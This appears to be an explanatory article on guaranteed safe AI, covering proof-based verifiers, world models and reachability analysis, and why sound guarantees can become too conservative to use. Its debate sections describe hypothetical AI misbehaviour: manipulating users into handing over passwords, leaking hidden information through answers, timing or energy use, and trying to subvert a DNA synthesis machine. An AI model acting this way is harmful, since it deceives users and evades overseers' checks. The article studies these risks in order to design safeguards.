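# Can sound safety guarantees for AI actions avoid being too cautious to use?

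## How a safety guarantee can be true and still useless

Guaranteed safe AI (GSAI) is a family of proposals for using mathematical proof to make AI systems safe, instead of relying mainly on testing as developers do now. Under these proposals, an AI's output takes effect only after a separate program has proved that the output meets a stated safety standard. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, named and defined the family in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They argue that testers can miss a serious failure and that an adversary may be better at finding it.

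The approach is still mostly a plan. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes quantitative and formal verification as a possible foundation for safe systems, but says current methods cannot give strong assurances about how frontier systems behave.

One objection to GSAI applies even if all of its mathematics is correct. A proof of safety holds relative to a description of the world, and that description has to allow for everything its makers do not know. If it allows for too many possibilities, the proofs are still valid, but hardly any useful action can be proved safe. Critics expect this in most settings that matter, but supporters do not.

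### World model, specification and verifier

A GSAI system adds three parts to the AI itself. The world model is a mathematical description of what may happen as a result of the AI's output. The safety specification is a mathematical statement of which outcomes are acceptable, and with what probability. The verifier checks an action, or a policy (a rule for choosing actions), against the specification, relative to the world model.

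In the formal definition, the world model takes a state and an action and returns a credal set, which is a set of probability distributions over what comes next. It returns a set because the evidence may not single out one distribution. The specification assigns each pair of policy and world model a number between 0 and 1. The verifier computes or estimates that number, and the system qualifies if the result falls in a permitted range.

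Under the definition, the world model should also cover all potential future effects relevant to the specification, and over-approximate them conservatively "if feasible". That qualifier matters because a proof about the model applies to the world only if the model includes every harmful behaviour the world can produce. If the model omits one, that harm can still happen even when the proof is flawless.

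Computer scientists have long used this approach to check programs. Cousot's *Abstract Interpretation in a Nutshell* represents every possible run of a program as a curve and the errors as a forbidden zone. Testing checks only some of the curves, while a formal method checks a larger region that contains all of them. If this region doesn't touch the forbidden zone, no run of the program can produce those errors. If it does, the program may be faulty, or the region may just be too large, in which case the tool has raised a false alarm.

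Dalrymple and colleagues define a sound abstraction similarly. It consists of a coarser set of states, a relation that links each real state to the coarse states that describe it, and a rule for how the coarse states change. One can predict the next coarse state by letting the real system take a step and translating the result, or by translating the current state and letting the coarse model take the step. The abstraction is sound if every result of the first method is also a possible result of the second. The coarse model must therefore include every step the real system can take, but it may also include steps the real system never takes. Because its predictions need not be precise, the makers can model a person, for instance, as a set of possible behaviours, all of which the verifier must check.

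### What the verifier can certify

Suppose an AI chooses a drug dose *a* from 0 to 10. The drug's effect is *k* × *a*, where *k* is the patient's sensitivity, and an effect above 12 harms the patient. The treatment works only at doses of 5 or more. The true value of *k* is 1, so even the largest dose, with an effect of 10, is harmless.

The makers of the world model know *k* only to within a range, and the verifier certifies a dose only if no value in that range would lead to harm. It therefore certifies every dose up to 12/*K*, where *K* is the top of the range.

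| What the makers know about *k* | Largest certified dose | Share of the useful doses (5 to 10) certified |
|---|---|---|
| Between 0.9 and 1.2 | 10 | All |
| Between 0.9 and 1.6 | 7.5 | Half |
| Between 0.5 and 4 | 3 | None |
| At least 0.5, no upper limit | 0 | None |

All four guarantees are sound, since the true *k* lies in every range and no certified dose can do harm. They differ in precision, or how little the model allows beyond what can really occur. At a dose of 5, a model with *K* = 4 allows an effect of 20, while the real effect is 5, and this gap is the model's conservatism. Once *K* passes 2.4, a plausible level of uncertainty about a drug, the task becomes impossible.

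In the GSAI literature, Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each would give if it worked. The top level, which corresponds to the bottom row, uses no world model and requires the specification to hold in every possible world. They suggest this level for components such as sensors and say that it is out of reach for social phenomena. In the dose example, it certifies only a dose of zero, and a ranking by safety alone does not account for the loss of all other doses.

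A cautious specification can also shrink the certified set. Because harm is hard to define, some researchers write safety conditions that are sufficient for safety but not necessary. Suppose they forbid any effect above 6, to stay well below 12. Even if *k* is known to be at most 1.2, the verifier then certifies no dose above 5, which is the minimum for the treatment.

Bertrand Meyer, a software engineer writing in Communications of the ACM, calls an analysis sound if it rejects all violations and complete if it accepts all desirable cases. He points out that anyone can make an analysis sound by having it reject everything. A bank could likewise prevent all card fraud by refusing every card payment. For most interesting questions about programs, no analysis can be both sound and complete, so Meyer would keep soundness and measure precision, the share of rejected cases that are actual violations.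 He also warns that "false alarms kill an analyzer", because people stop using the tool.

Meyer's precision measure doesn't help much in the dose example. No dose from 0 to 10 is a real violation, so precision is zero whether the verifier rejects every dose above 3 or every dose above 0. The share of useful actions that the verifier certifies is more informative.

Guessing a narrower range doesn't solve the problem, because the true value may fall outside it. If the makers assume that *k* is at most 1.2 and a patient has *k* = 2, the verifier approves a dose of 10 and the effect is 20, even though the proof contains no mistake. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2017) describes the same problem for robots that learn while they move. A tighter bound on unknown disturbances gives the robot a larger safe region to learn in, but a bound that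 misses part of the real disturbance may let the robot break its safety constraints.

### How a guarantee decays with its horizon

Choosing the dose is a single decision. A system that acts repeatedly needs a guarantee over a horizon, which is the number of steps or length of time the guarantee covers. Over a long horizon, even a very good world model becomes unreliable.

Dalrymple and colleagues consider a verifier that has proved that a policy meets its specification for *n* steps, using a world model that is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. The policy then meets the specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)^*n*. With ε = 0.001, the guaranteed probability of safety is about 0.37 after 1,000 steps and about 0.00005 after 10,000. It stays at 0.99 or higher for only ten steps. Guaranteeing 0.99 over 10,000 steps requires a model that errs about once in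 a million steps.

The formula assumes that ε limits the chance of an error at each step given that there were no errors before it. If the makers know only the overall chance of an error at each step, they can safely do no more than add the chances up. The guaranteed probability of no errors is then 1 − *n*ε, which is exactly zero after 1,000 steps.

The calculation is not a forecast, because it treats every error in the model as a violation of the specification, and presumably most errors would do no damage. The real system might run for years without trouble, but the guarantee gives no grounds for saying so.

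The same authors propose deploying an AI for a limited period, after which it must pass verification again or move to a safe mode. Shorter periods are easier to verify, but shortening them does not by itself stop the overall guarantee from decaying. A thousand periods of ten steps, each with a guarantee of 0.99, have the same combined guarantee of 0.00005. The gain has to come between periods, when monitors may catch an error in the model before it matters and engineers can correct it.

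### Four sources of looseness

The range from 0.5 to 4 stops the treatment no matter what caused the range, but the cause determines what anyone can do about it.

Sometimes the makers know enough, but the verifier calculates badly. Suppose *k* lies between 0.9 and 1.2, and the model computes the effect as the amount the body absorbs, 3*ka*, minus the amount it eliminates, 2*ka*. The effect is therefore *ka*, which is at most 1.2*a*. A verifier that works with intervals takes the largest value of the first term, 3.6*a*, and subtracts the smallest value of the second, 1.8*a*, although no patient has both values of *k* at once. It therefore gets a maximum effect of 1.8*a* and certifies doses only up to about 6.7. If it splits the range of *k* into three equal pieces and checks each separately, the ceiling rises to about 8.6, and with thirty pieces it rises to about 9.8. The ceiling rises without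 any new information about the patient because the error is in the calculation, and more computing reduces it. Cousot notes, however, that a more precise abstraction is often more complex and takes more computation.

A guarantee can also be too cautious because its designers lack knowledge, and fixing that takes data. *Data-based Low-conservative Nonlinear Safe Control Learning* (2026) shows this in controllers built from recorded measurements. The recordings contain one sequence of disturbances, but the designers don't know which, so they guard against every sequence within a bound, and performance falls as the disturbance grows. A better estimate of the actual sequence would tighten the bound.

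A doctor can easily get data on the dose if *k* already has a known upper limit. With *k* at most 4, the doctor can safely give a dose of 3 and measure the effect. If the reading is 3, give or take 0.6, then *k* lies between 0.8 and 1.2 and the verifier can certify every dose. With no upper limit on *k*, the only certified dose is 0, which has no effect whatever *k* is. The doctor then learns nothing about *k* from the dose and has to get a limit from another source. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) describes this problem as a practical bottleneck, since learning systems often need an initial safe policy or safe set before anyone can certify their exploration.

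Data can also contradict the assumptions behind a safety guarantee. In the method of *Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2021), a vehicle learns about disturbances as it operates, and its safe region has to change where they violate those assumptions.

That work also separates uncertainty due to limited data from randomness in the system itself, such as wind. Suppose that *k* varies between 0.5 and 4 from patient to patient, and that no test reveals it beforehand. More records will show how often each value occurs, but they won't determine the value for the next patient. Under a rule that forbids any harm, the ceiling of 3 is then correct, even though a patient whose *k* turns out to be 1 could safely have taken more. Allowing a higher dose requires changing the specification. A dose of 5 harms patients with *k* above 2.4, and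 if they are at most one in 10,000, the verifier can approve that dose under a specification that tolerates that rate of harm.

Even this approach fails if an opponent picks the value. Suppose someone can tamper with the drug after the AI has chosen the dose, setting *k* anywhere from 0.5 to 4. At any dose above 3, the opponent will choose a *k* that causes harm. Frequencies from past patients are useless here, and the ceiling of 3 is not overly cautious, because the worst case in the model is the one that will occur. A sealed vial would help, because it would prevent the tampering and make a model with fewer possibilities accurate.

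The review of safe reinforcement learning traces conservatism to dividing a continuous space into cells, assuming limits on how fast a function can change, and adding margins for uncertainty. The division into cells reflects limited computation, while the margins largely reflect limited knowledge. In practice, both contribute to the same bound, so an engineer can't tell from its size alone whether to buy computers or run experiments.

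### When a guarantee is vacuous

Engineers who verify hardware and software call a meaningless pass "vacuous". *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking* (Kupferman and Vardi, 2003) gives the example of a requirement that every request is eventually followed by a grant, which a system satisfies vacuously if nobody ever sends a request. According to *Bounded Loops* (2026), checking for such cases is now a standard step in commercial verification tools, but the hand-written checks that developers place on AI agents' work have no equivalent.

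Learning theorists call a bound on error vacuous when it is too large to exclude anything. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) gives the example of a guarantee that a network will misclassify new images with a probability below 500%. For years, the known bounds for large neural networks were vacuous. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, then computed bounds below 1 for networks with millions of parameters. They cautioned that one vacuous bound does not rule out a better one under the same assumptions, which is a reason not to dismiss a type of guarantee too quickly. However, *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) points out that later bounds for language models such as GPT-2 and LLaMA2 apply to modified versions of the networks, so it is unclear how much can be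 learned from them about the originals.

For a safety guarantee there are three tests of vacuity:

- The bound on the probability of harm is 1 or more. The added-up version of the horizon calculation reaches this point after 1,000 steps. The other version never quite does, though a guaranteed 0.00005 chance of safety is hardly better.
- The certified action set is empty. This can happen when inaction is itself dangerous: as Dalrymple and colleagues observe, nobody can safely switch off the controller of a moving car, which is why they want a trustworthy backup system. It also happens if the specification demands results. Require an effective dose as well as a harmless one, and with *k* anywhere up to 4 no dose qualifies.
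- The certified action set holds only inaction, like the dose of 0 when *k* has no upper limit.

These tests catch only the extreme cases. If *k* may be as high as 4 and the specification covers only harm, the guarantee passes all three tests even though none of the doses it allows would treat the patient. It passes because the verifier has proved that a range of real doses, everything up to 3, is harmless.

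## The dispute over world models for guaranteed safe AI

People in the debate over guaranteed safe AI disagree about whether anyone can build a sound world model for the settings where advanced AI is dangerous and still have useful actions left to certify. Few deny that a proof against such a model would be worth having.

The first claims for the approach were sweeping. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, argued that AI which provably meets human requirements would soon be feasible, and that no other path guarantees safe, controlled artificial general intelligence (AGI). The broader GSAI paper appeared in May 2024, and objections followed within months. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, criticized the idea of proofs about the physical world. Hatfield-Dodds (2024), who had turned down an offer to co-author the GSAI paper, said in *Formal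 Verification is Overrated* that he likes formal verification and wants a portfolio of methods, but that many papers claim too much. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the GSAI paper, answered both critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), and the debate continued in forum comments.

### Accuracy without exactness

Dickson says that formal verification deduces guarantees from a fully specified set of rules, which physics, chemistry and biology are far from having. Even with those rules, he argues, a proof about the world would need detailed data on its starting state. He gives the example of the Perseverance Mars lander, whose engineers had a guarantee that the onboard software was free of bugs but no guarantee for the landing itself. A defective transistor could still have made the software fail.

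Ammann accepts that every guarantee is about a model, but denies that the model must be exact. A model can include the claim that a temperature is below 50 without specifying its exact value, and that claim can be true even if nobody knows the temperature. Missing data on the starting state would ruin a model that predicts a single outcome, but a model that gives ranges can allow for this by widening them.

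This answers the objection that nobody can build a sound model of a physical system, but the ranges may still be too wide to use, as they were for the drug dose. Ammann acknowledges this problem in *Guaranteed Safe AI?*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. She says she could easily draw up a toxicity model so uncertain that following it would mean synthesising nothing. She hopes that research will keep narrowing the uncertainty while the model stays conservative about whatever remains uncertain.

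Her example of a good simple model is a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind. Its makers trained it in simulation, where the hardest thing to model was the contact between the ball and the bat's soft rubber. An approximation with three extra springs was good enough for the robot to beat most human players. As Ammann notes, nobody has certified a limit on the approximation's error. The makers could do without one because a wrong prediction in table tennis only loses a point. A safety proof does need such a limit, and these limits tend to be loose.

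In a comment on her post, Hatfield-Dodds called it "risible" to claim that sound over-approximations can be feasible without being vacuous. He had given his reasons in an earlier exchange under *Provably Safe AI*, a list of projects that Goldhaber and Omohundro published in 2024. He argued that safety is a property of a whole system, including its social surroundings, and he saw fatal difficulties in writing either a world model or a specification for that. As an exercise, he suggested a biology lab where the verifier should block unsafe outcomes without blocking the research of Kevin Esvelt, a biologist known for gene drives, which spread altered genes through wild populations. Such research may be valuable, but a coarse model would have trouble distinguishing it from an attack.

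He also thinks that monitoring a system while it runs is an excellent idea, but that it would be pointless if anybody really had a guarantee. This point is weaker, because the monitor is there to catch errors in the world model.

### Whether the model must be as clever as the AI

In the forum discussion of the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, one critic argued that conservatism helps very little. Suppose an AI writes software and a verifier decides whether it may run. Some programs are harmless, and others hide a zero-day, a security hole that defenders don't yet know about. If the world model can't distinguish them, the verifier has to treat every program as dangerous, and no code runs. The critic argued that a world model able to distinguish them would probably need nearly as much intelligence as the AI that wrote the code.

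A defender replied that the model needs to predict only the variables that matter to the specification, over the range of outputs the AI may produce. Engineers can prove that a bridge will withstand an earthquake of a given size without modelling the earth's climate, and cryptographers can prove a protocol unbreakable, under stated assumptions, without modelling the people who use it. A specification such as "the AI will never copy itself to an external computer" might likewise need only a modest model.

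The critic was not persuaded, because the variables in a specification can depend on almost anything else. If a specification forbids deaths, for example, a death may have causes in any part of the world, and a model that omits one of those parts is unsound. The critic also pointed out that engineers can already check bridges and protocols with existing tools, so those successes don't show that a newly built world model would let anyone certify more.

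The defender's best answer was that the world model can cover a narrow subject in detail while the AI's knowledge is broad. A detailed model of the human body might settle whether a chemical is harmful to swallow, even if the AI designing the drug knows many things that the model leaves out. Chess is a clearer example, because learning the rules is much easier than learning to play well. Someone could train a network on the rules, estimate how often it errs, and then prove that, under the network's version of the rules, a chess AI can't lose within a certain number of moves. Human testers would find only the losing sequences of moves that they happened to try.

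The chess proof doesn't require predicting the opponent's moves, because the rules define every move an opponent can make and the verifier checks them all. Few other settings have such a complete list. The defender also admitted that the learned rules may contain errors and that the chess AI might exploit those errors.

The critic raised a related worry about Bengio's Bayesian proposal, asking how an AI that is conservative over a million models would ever do anything.

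### Which code could run

In the code example, what the world model must include depends on the program. For a program that sorts a list, the specification can require that the output contains the same items in sorted order, that the program stays within its own memory and that it never opens a network connection. The world model then consists of the programming language, the machine and all possible inputs, so a zero-day vulnerability elsewhere in the world doesn't affect the proof.

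Dalrymple and colleagues propose a similar approach for translating C code into Rust. The new program must behave like the old one and be free of specified classes of vulnerability. The world model specifies which inputs the program may receive and what an attacker can do. The verifier can reject every program that comes without a proof, including many harmless ones, so it doesn't have to recognise safe code by inspecting it.

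How much code is allowed to run then depends on how often an AI can write useful programs with proofs. In *Provably Safe AI*, a talk on AI-written verified code, Tegmark reports success rates of 82% in Dafny, a language designed for verification, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean, a language for mathematical proofs. The claim that no code would ever run is therefore too strong. But each of these programs needs a formal specification, and most software has none.

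The critic's argument is stronger for harm that the specification or the model leaves out. A zero-day may belong to a class of vulnerability that nobody has specified. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the hardware. Including the hardware in the model would close that gap but make the proof much harder. A program that writes emails to customers is a more difficult case, because its code can be flawless while its messages defraud the people who read them. To certify it, the makers need a model of the readers, and the critic's dilemma applies fully to that model.

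### The virus screen

Dickson observes that today's DNA synthesis machines come with no guarantee that they can't make smallpox. He argues that such a guarantee would be so valuable that we could readily name examples if proving it were remotely practical. According to Ammann's summary, he also thinks that predicting a virus's virulence would require simulating an entire body at the molecular level.

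Ammann replies that a simulation like that would be necessary for predicting how many times a patient will cough. To guarantee that a virus will not infect humans, she proposes modelling how each protein the virus codes for interacts with each protein on the outer membrane of human cells, within a patch of membrane about 100 nanometres in radius. If no viral protein can help the virus into a cell, the virus can't infect anyone. With 30 viral proteins and 3,000 human ones, for example, this would take 90,000 small simulations instead of one impossibly large one.

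The screen over-approximates because entering a cell is necessary for infection but doesn't always cause disease. Ammann says it would also rule out some helpful gene therapies. Many of these use modified viruses to carry a gene into the patient's cells, so the screen would reject them for an ability they need in order to work. How restrictive the screen is therefore depends on who uses the machine. It might never reject a product from a company that makes enzymes for detergents, while a gene-therapy lab could lose most of its products.

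A sound screen is also harder to build than the description suggests. Herpes simplex uses several proteins together to enter a cell, so checking viral proteins one at a time could clear a virus that gets in. Checking every pair as well would add about 1.3 million simulations in the example above, and herpes simplex needs more than two proteins. Influenza attaches to a sugar on the cell surface, so the model must cover sugars too. A specification about infection also doesn't cover toxin genes, which can do harm without infecting anyone. Engineers could repair each gap, but each repair requires more computation or blocks more sequences.

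Ammann herself calls binding to human proteins too broad a measure, because it also catches useful sequences such as drugs. She would next collect antibodies that each neutralise one of the flagged proteins, and refuse synthesis only where no antibody works. That would allow many more sequences, perhaps including gene therapies, but it would weaken the guarantee from "nothing made here can infect people" to "a treatment exists for anything that can". The weaker guarantee protects people only if someone detects an outbreak and clinics produce the antibodies in time, so a model of that protection would have to include hospitals and supply chains. Ammann offers the scheme as an illustration and says it is too hard for current capabilities.

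Omohundro's version doesn't require modeling the biology. A safety board lists the permitted sequences, and the proof shows only that the machine can't make any others, even when an AI tries to subvert it. The world model therefore needs to cover only the machine and its possible attackers. But the machine blocks every new sequence until the board approves it, so researchers face the same caution as a wait for approval. How usable the machine is depends on how fast the board can work, which a proof can't improve.

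### People as sets of behaviours

Many world models for advanced AI will have to include people. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both highly accurate and interpretable, and note that such a model would itself amount to an AGI. They therefore use sets of possible behaviours instead.

The proposal is easiest to defend where something outside a person's mind limits the set of things they might do, as physics limits how far a pedestrian can move in a second. It is much harder to defend for conversation. Ammann aims GSAI at AI systems that may be unsafe to talk to directly because they could model and exploit human psychology. One commenter asked her how anyone could produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology, or a specification that forbids exploiting it. If the set includes everything a reader might do after a message from the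 AI, it includes handing over a password, and almost no message passes. If the makers leave that out, the AI may find a message that gets the reader to do it.

Another commenter based an answer on Ammann's defence against hidden messages. Ammann suggests that the verifier check that a solution is correct and that it is the only correct one. The AI can then only give the solution or decline, which conveys at most one bit of information. The commenter added the assumption that people are safe from any manipulation shorter than *N* bits, and a rule that they use the system no more than *N* times.

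This does over-approximate psychology without needing a theory of the mind, because it allows for every message that *N* bits can encode. But it is extremely restrictive, since a short paragraph of English carries hundreds of bits. The commenter conceded that nobody knows a safe value for *N*, and that an AI could leak further information through its response time or energy use.

Most practical problems also have many correct solutions. Instead of requiring a unique solution, Ammann would accept a limit on the information in the AI's choice. For example, if 1,000 solutions would all pass, picking one conveys about 10 bits. The commenter who raised the challenge wanted to know what fraction of economically valuable work fits within limits like these. Nobody in the discussion gave a figure, although one would be more useful for judging GSAI's usefulness than anything else in the exchange.

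In a general reply to doubts about accuracy, Dalrymple and colleagues argue that an AI is most dangerous if it can reliably carry out complicated plans, and that if the world is predictable enough for that, people can build sufficiently accurate models of it. This inference is doubtful because an AI needs only one plan that works, while the verifier must account for every plan that might work. The AI may also make its predictions with a neural network that nobody can use in a proof.

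They add that every safety strategy rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They are right, and testing also relies on a large assumption, that the system will meet conditions similar to those in the tests. But this doesn't settle whether the guarantees would be useful. A developer who relies on tests can release a product despite doubts about the assumptions, whereas a sound world model has to include those doubts as wider ranges, so the verifier certifies fewer actions.

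### Designing systems for proof

Hatfield-Dodds objects that reality is complicated and partly unknown. Omohundro answers that engineers routinely deal with this by designing things they can analyse. Chip designers, for example, follow rules that give strong guarantees about how a chip will behave. On this view, the makers of a GSAI system should design as much of its environment as they can so that it suits the proof, instead of modelling whatever environment they find.

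In another comment, Omohundro argues that complex systems are very unlikely to be safe by accident, and that by Gödel's completeness theorem any safety property that really holds has a formal proof. But the theorem guarantees a proof only for statements that are true in every world the axioms allow. A property that holds in the real world but fails in another world the axioms allow can't be proved from them. In the previous section's example, a dose of 10 was harmless to the patient, but a verifier that allowed for a sensitivity of 4 could never have proved that.

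Designing for proof also makes AI systems less competitive. In the discussion of Goldhaber and Omohundro's list, one defender wrote that an AI that can't prove its actions safe shouldn't act in a dangerous setting. A critic replied that such a rule would almost certainly be cripplingly uncompetitive, even after a massive effort to improve verification.

Both sides expect AI to make proofs easier to produce. Dickson objects that the hardest work is modelling and specification, and that AI able to do that work will arrive too late. Ammann expects AI assistants to draft models that human experts then audit, and points to early systems that write models of their surroundings as code. Most of the measured progress is in proof, where Dickson already accepts that AI will help. Tegmark reports that the success rate for automatic verification rose from 68% to 96% in a year, but this is little evidence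 that anyone can specify what a program should do to the world. A commenter with experience of provable security in cryptography recalled that researchers there took decades to define concepts that seem much simpler.

### How far each side expects guarantees to reach

| | Where guarantees could be useful | Where they could not |
|---|---|---|
| Tegmark and Omohundro | Powerful AI in general | No domain excluded in principle |
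| Ammann | Well-understood domains such as power grids and supply chains | Chatbots, and problems that turn on what individual people do |
| Goldhaber | The same domains first, then neighbouring ones | Chatbots, for now |
| Dickson | Software, plus rough estimates of failure rates elsewhere | Strong proofs about physical systems |
| Hatfield-Dodds | As a complement to testing | Broad, open settings |

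Ammann considers a domain suitable if scientists understand it well and chaotic dynamics don't dominate it. She thinks many narrow applications could together cover a wide range of uses. Goldhaber compares the plan to a spreading oil spot, with verified infrastructure leaving fewer openings for a rogue AI while researchers extend the models to messier domains.

Omohundro's ambitions are wider, and the list he wrote with Goldhaber includes formalising money, contracts, voting and government. A commenter doubted that anyone could formalise human values in time. Omohundro replied by describing proofs that mechanisms such as prediction markets and new voting methods work as designed. The commenter thought this was more feasible but much less ambitious, and that it wouldn't address threats such as AI-designed bioweapons, to which Omohundro replied that it was only the first stage.

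Hatfield-Dodds complains of a similar shift among defenders generally. They describe GSAI as suited to closed, well-understood domains when defending its feasibility, but say that current and near-future AI needs rigorous guarantees when arguing for its importance. He concedes that different people often make the two claims. Ammann answers that secure infrastructure would reduce the damage any rogue AI could do, whether or not that AI is itself under a guarantee. That is a good reason to verify power grids and software, but it leaves open how to certify the general-purpose systems that made people want guarantees.

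### The bet on an unpickable lock

One project on Goldhaber and Omohundro's list is a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody can pick it. Hatfield-Dodds called this a "beautifully compact crux for the overall approach". He offered to bet up to $10,000 of his own money, at odds of up to ten to one, that nobody would attempt it or that the attempt would fail in design, in manufacture or because someone picked the lock. A co-author of the GSAI paper accepted the bet.

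Hatfield-Dodds wins the bet at the end of 2026 if there is no formally verified lock design, if the proof doesn't rule out mechanical picking, or if manufacturers have made fewer than three consistent copies. Otherwise, experts have until the end of 2027 to pick one of the locks. He wins if they succeed, and his opponent wins if they make credible attempts and fail. If nobody makes a credible attempt, both sides give half their stakes to charity. The design must allow at least a thousand different keys, and the experts may study it in advance.

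Conservatism is a problem even in the world model for a lock, which has no psychology and only one useful action, opening for its key. If the model lets the attacker insert an object of any shape, one of those shapes is the key, so no working lock can pass. The makers therefore have to limit what the attacker can know or do in the model, but a clever attacker may find a method outside those limits. One participant in the discussion thought defining "picking" would be a large part of the work.

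Hatfield-Dodds might win at the first deadline only because nobody tried to build the lock, so a win would be weak evidence that the proof is impossible. A lock that survived expert attack would be better evidence for the other side, though mainly about small mechanical devices. In early 2025 Hatfield-Dodds wrote that he would love to see a demonstration project "and perhaps lose my bet". As of October 2026, the first deadline is less than three months away.

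## Reachability analysis: how error grows with time and dimension

Control engineers have computed sound over-approximations of moving systems for decades, mainly through reachability analysis, and they can often measure how loose their results are. The reachable set at a given time contains every state the system can be in, given any permitted starting state and disturbances. A verifier usually can't compute this set exactly, so it checks a larger set that contains it, as Cousot's method does for programs.

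In most of the examples below, the engineers know the system's equations and a limit on every disturbance, so nearly all the looseness comes from calculation. A world model for an advanced AI would have the same calculation errors, plus errors from whatever its makers don't know about the world.

### Computing the set one step at a time

Krsmanović, Ladner and Finkbeiner (2026), in *RAZeR*, give a simplified version of the usual algorithm. The verifier begins with the set of possible starting states and repeats four operations:

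1. It approximates the equations near one point by a linear map, which can only rotate, stretch, flatten or shear a set.
2. It applies that map to the whole current set.
3. It enlarges the result by a bound on the error of the linear approximation.
4. It replaces the result with a simpler set that contains it.

The last operation keeps the computation manageable, since an exact description of the set would get longer at every step. But both this operation and the enlargement before it add states that the system can't reach. The next step treats these extra states as reachable and adds more around them.

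### The wrapping effect

Suppose a system turns every state by 45 degrees around the origin at each step, and the verifier can store only boxes with sides parallel to the axes. It starts with a square 2 units wide. After one step the square stands on one corner, and the smallest box around it is 2√2, or about 2.83, units wide. At the next step the verifier turns this whole box, including the corners that the system can't reach, so the new box is √2 times as wide as the last. After eight steps the true square is back where it began, but the verifier's box is (√2)^8 = 16 times as wide as the square.

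Ramon Moore, who developed interval arithmetic in the 1960s, described this problem, now called the wrapping effect. *Lagrangian Reachabililty* (2017) lists it as a major cause of lost precision in rigorous methods for differential equations.

Unlike most numerical errors, this one gets worse with smaller steps. If the system turns by an angle θ per step, the box widens by a factor of cos θ + sin θ each time. With one-degree steps, the box is about 480 times too wide after a full turn. As the steps shrink further, that number approaches e^(2π), or about 535.

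A system with *d* variables might consist of *d*/2 such rotating pairs. At 45 degrees per step, the area of each pair's box doubles, so the total volume grows by a factor of 2^(*d*/2) per step. With 12 variables, that is a factor of 64 per step and about 3 × 10^14 after a full turn. But each side of the box is then only 16 times too wide, so for a specification that limits one variable at a time, the error is no worse in 12 dimensions than in two. The volume matters if the verifier has to cut the box into small pieces and check each one.

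### Exponential growth with time

A general bound on error growth uses the Lipschitz constant *L* of the equations. If two states are δ apart, their rates of change differ by at most *L*δ, so an error in the starting state grows by a factor of at most e^(*Lt*) in time *t*. With *L* = 1, an error of 0.01 could grow to 1.5 by time 5 and to 220 by time 10. If the specification allows an error of up to 1, the guarantee holds until about time 4.6. Measuring the starting state a thousand times more accurately would extend it only to about time 11.5.

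For many systems this bound is far too large. A system that turns steadily at one radian per unit of time has *L* = 1, so the bound allows errors to grow 535-fold in a full turn, although the real errors don't grow at all. Boxing approaches the same factor as its steps shrink. A system in which every error shrinks as e^(−*t*) also has *L* = 1, because *L* doesn't depend on whether the equations push nearby paths apart or pull them together.

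In a chaotic system, nearby paths separate exponentially whatever the algorithm. For example, take a number between 0 and 1, double it at each step and drop the whole-number part. If the starting value is uncertain by 0.001, the uncertainty after ten steps is 1.024, so the exact reachable set covers the entire range. Halving the initial uncertainty extends the forecast by only one step. Ammann therefore has good reason to leave out domains dominated by chaotic dynamics.

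Some guarantees about chaotic systems can still hold forever. In the doubling example, the number never leaves the range from 0 to 1, even when nobody can predict where in that range it will be. A specification that only requires a system to stay within some region may therefore be provable even when a detailed forecast is impossible.

When a computed reachable set grows very quickly, engineers can simulate many runs to help find the cause. If the runs also spread out, the growth is real. If they stay close together, the growth probably comes from the calculation, although the simulations might have missed the few starting states that lead elsewhere.

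### Exponential growth with dimension

Hamilton-Jacobi methods avoid the wrapping effect by covering the whole space of states with a grid. For each grid point, they compute whether the worst possible disturbances could force the system into danger from there. They can represent a reachable set of almost any shape, but with 100 points per axis, a system with six variables needs 10^12 points, which would take 8 terabytes to store at eight bytes each. A drone model with 12 variables would need 10^24.

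This growth is called the curse of dimensionality. A box avoids it because describing one takes only two numbers per variable. The verifier's designers therefore have to choose between a detailed description that takes too much computation and a simple shape that may fit badly.

Large systems are still hard to analyze when recorded data replaces the equations. The survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) reports that sampling a large network of connected systems can take a very large amount of data from many separate starting states, and that the resulting optimization problem can have too many constraints to solve. It also reports that methods based on known equations can't be applied directly to such networks.

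### Shapes that follow the dynamics

In the 1980s Rudolf Lohner reduced the wrapping effect by letting the enclosing box turn with the set. Many current tools reduce it further by using zonotopes. A zonotope is defined by a centre and a list of arrows called generators. It contains every point reachable from the centre by multiplying each arrow by a number between −1 and 1 and adding the results. Two perpendicular arrows of equal length make a square. Turning the arrows turns the square, so the 45-degree example produces no error.

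For nonlinear systems, the third operation of the algorithm adds new arrows at every step, and the verifier eventually has to reduce their number. It can put a box around the surplus arrows, or lengthen the arrows it keeps until they cover the others. Krsmanović and colleagues choose between these options for each arrow by estimating how much error each option would cause after the next step. In almost all of the eleven nonlinear scenarios they tested, this produced tighter final sets than the best single method, and it added an average of 10% to the run time. Their method did worse on two kinds of benchmark where it predicted the next step poorly.

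For linear systems, more computation can make the calculation error as small as desired. *Fully-Automated Verification of Linear Systems Using Inner- and Outer-Approximations of Reachable Sets* (2022) proves that its algorithm, which repeatedly halves the time step, meets any chosen error bound in finite time. This works only because the algorithm avoids the wrapping effect, which would otherwise cancel the gain from smaller steps.

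Taylor models, an alternative for nonlinear systems, describe the state as a polynomial in time and the initial deviations, plus a small interval that bounds the polynomial's error. Because every variable depends on the same initial deviations, the verifier can track how the variables move together, information that the interval calculation in the drug example lost. But the polynomials can be very long. A full polynomial of degree 10 in seven variables has 19,448 terms, so tools drop most of the terms and widen the interval to compensate.

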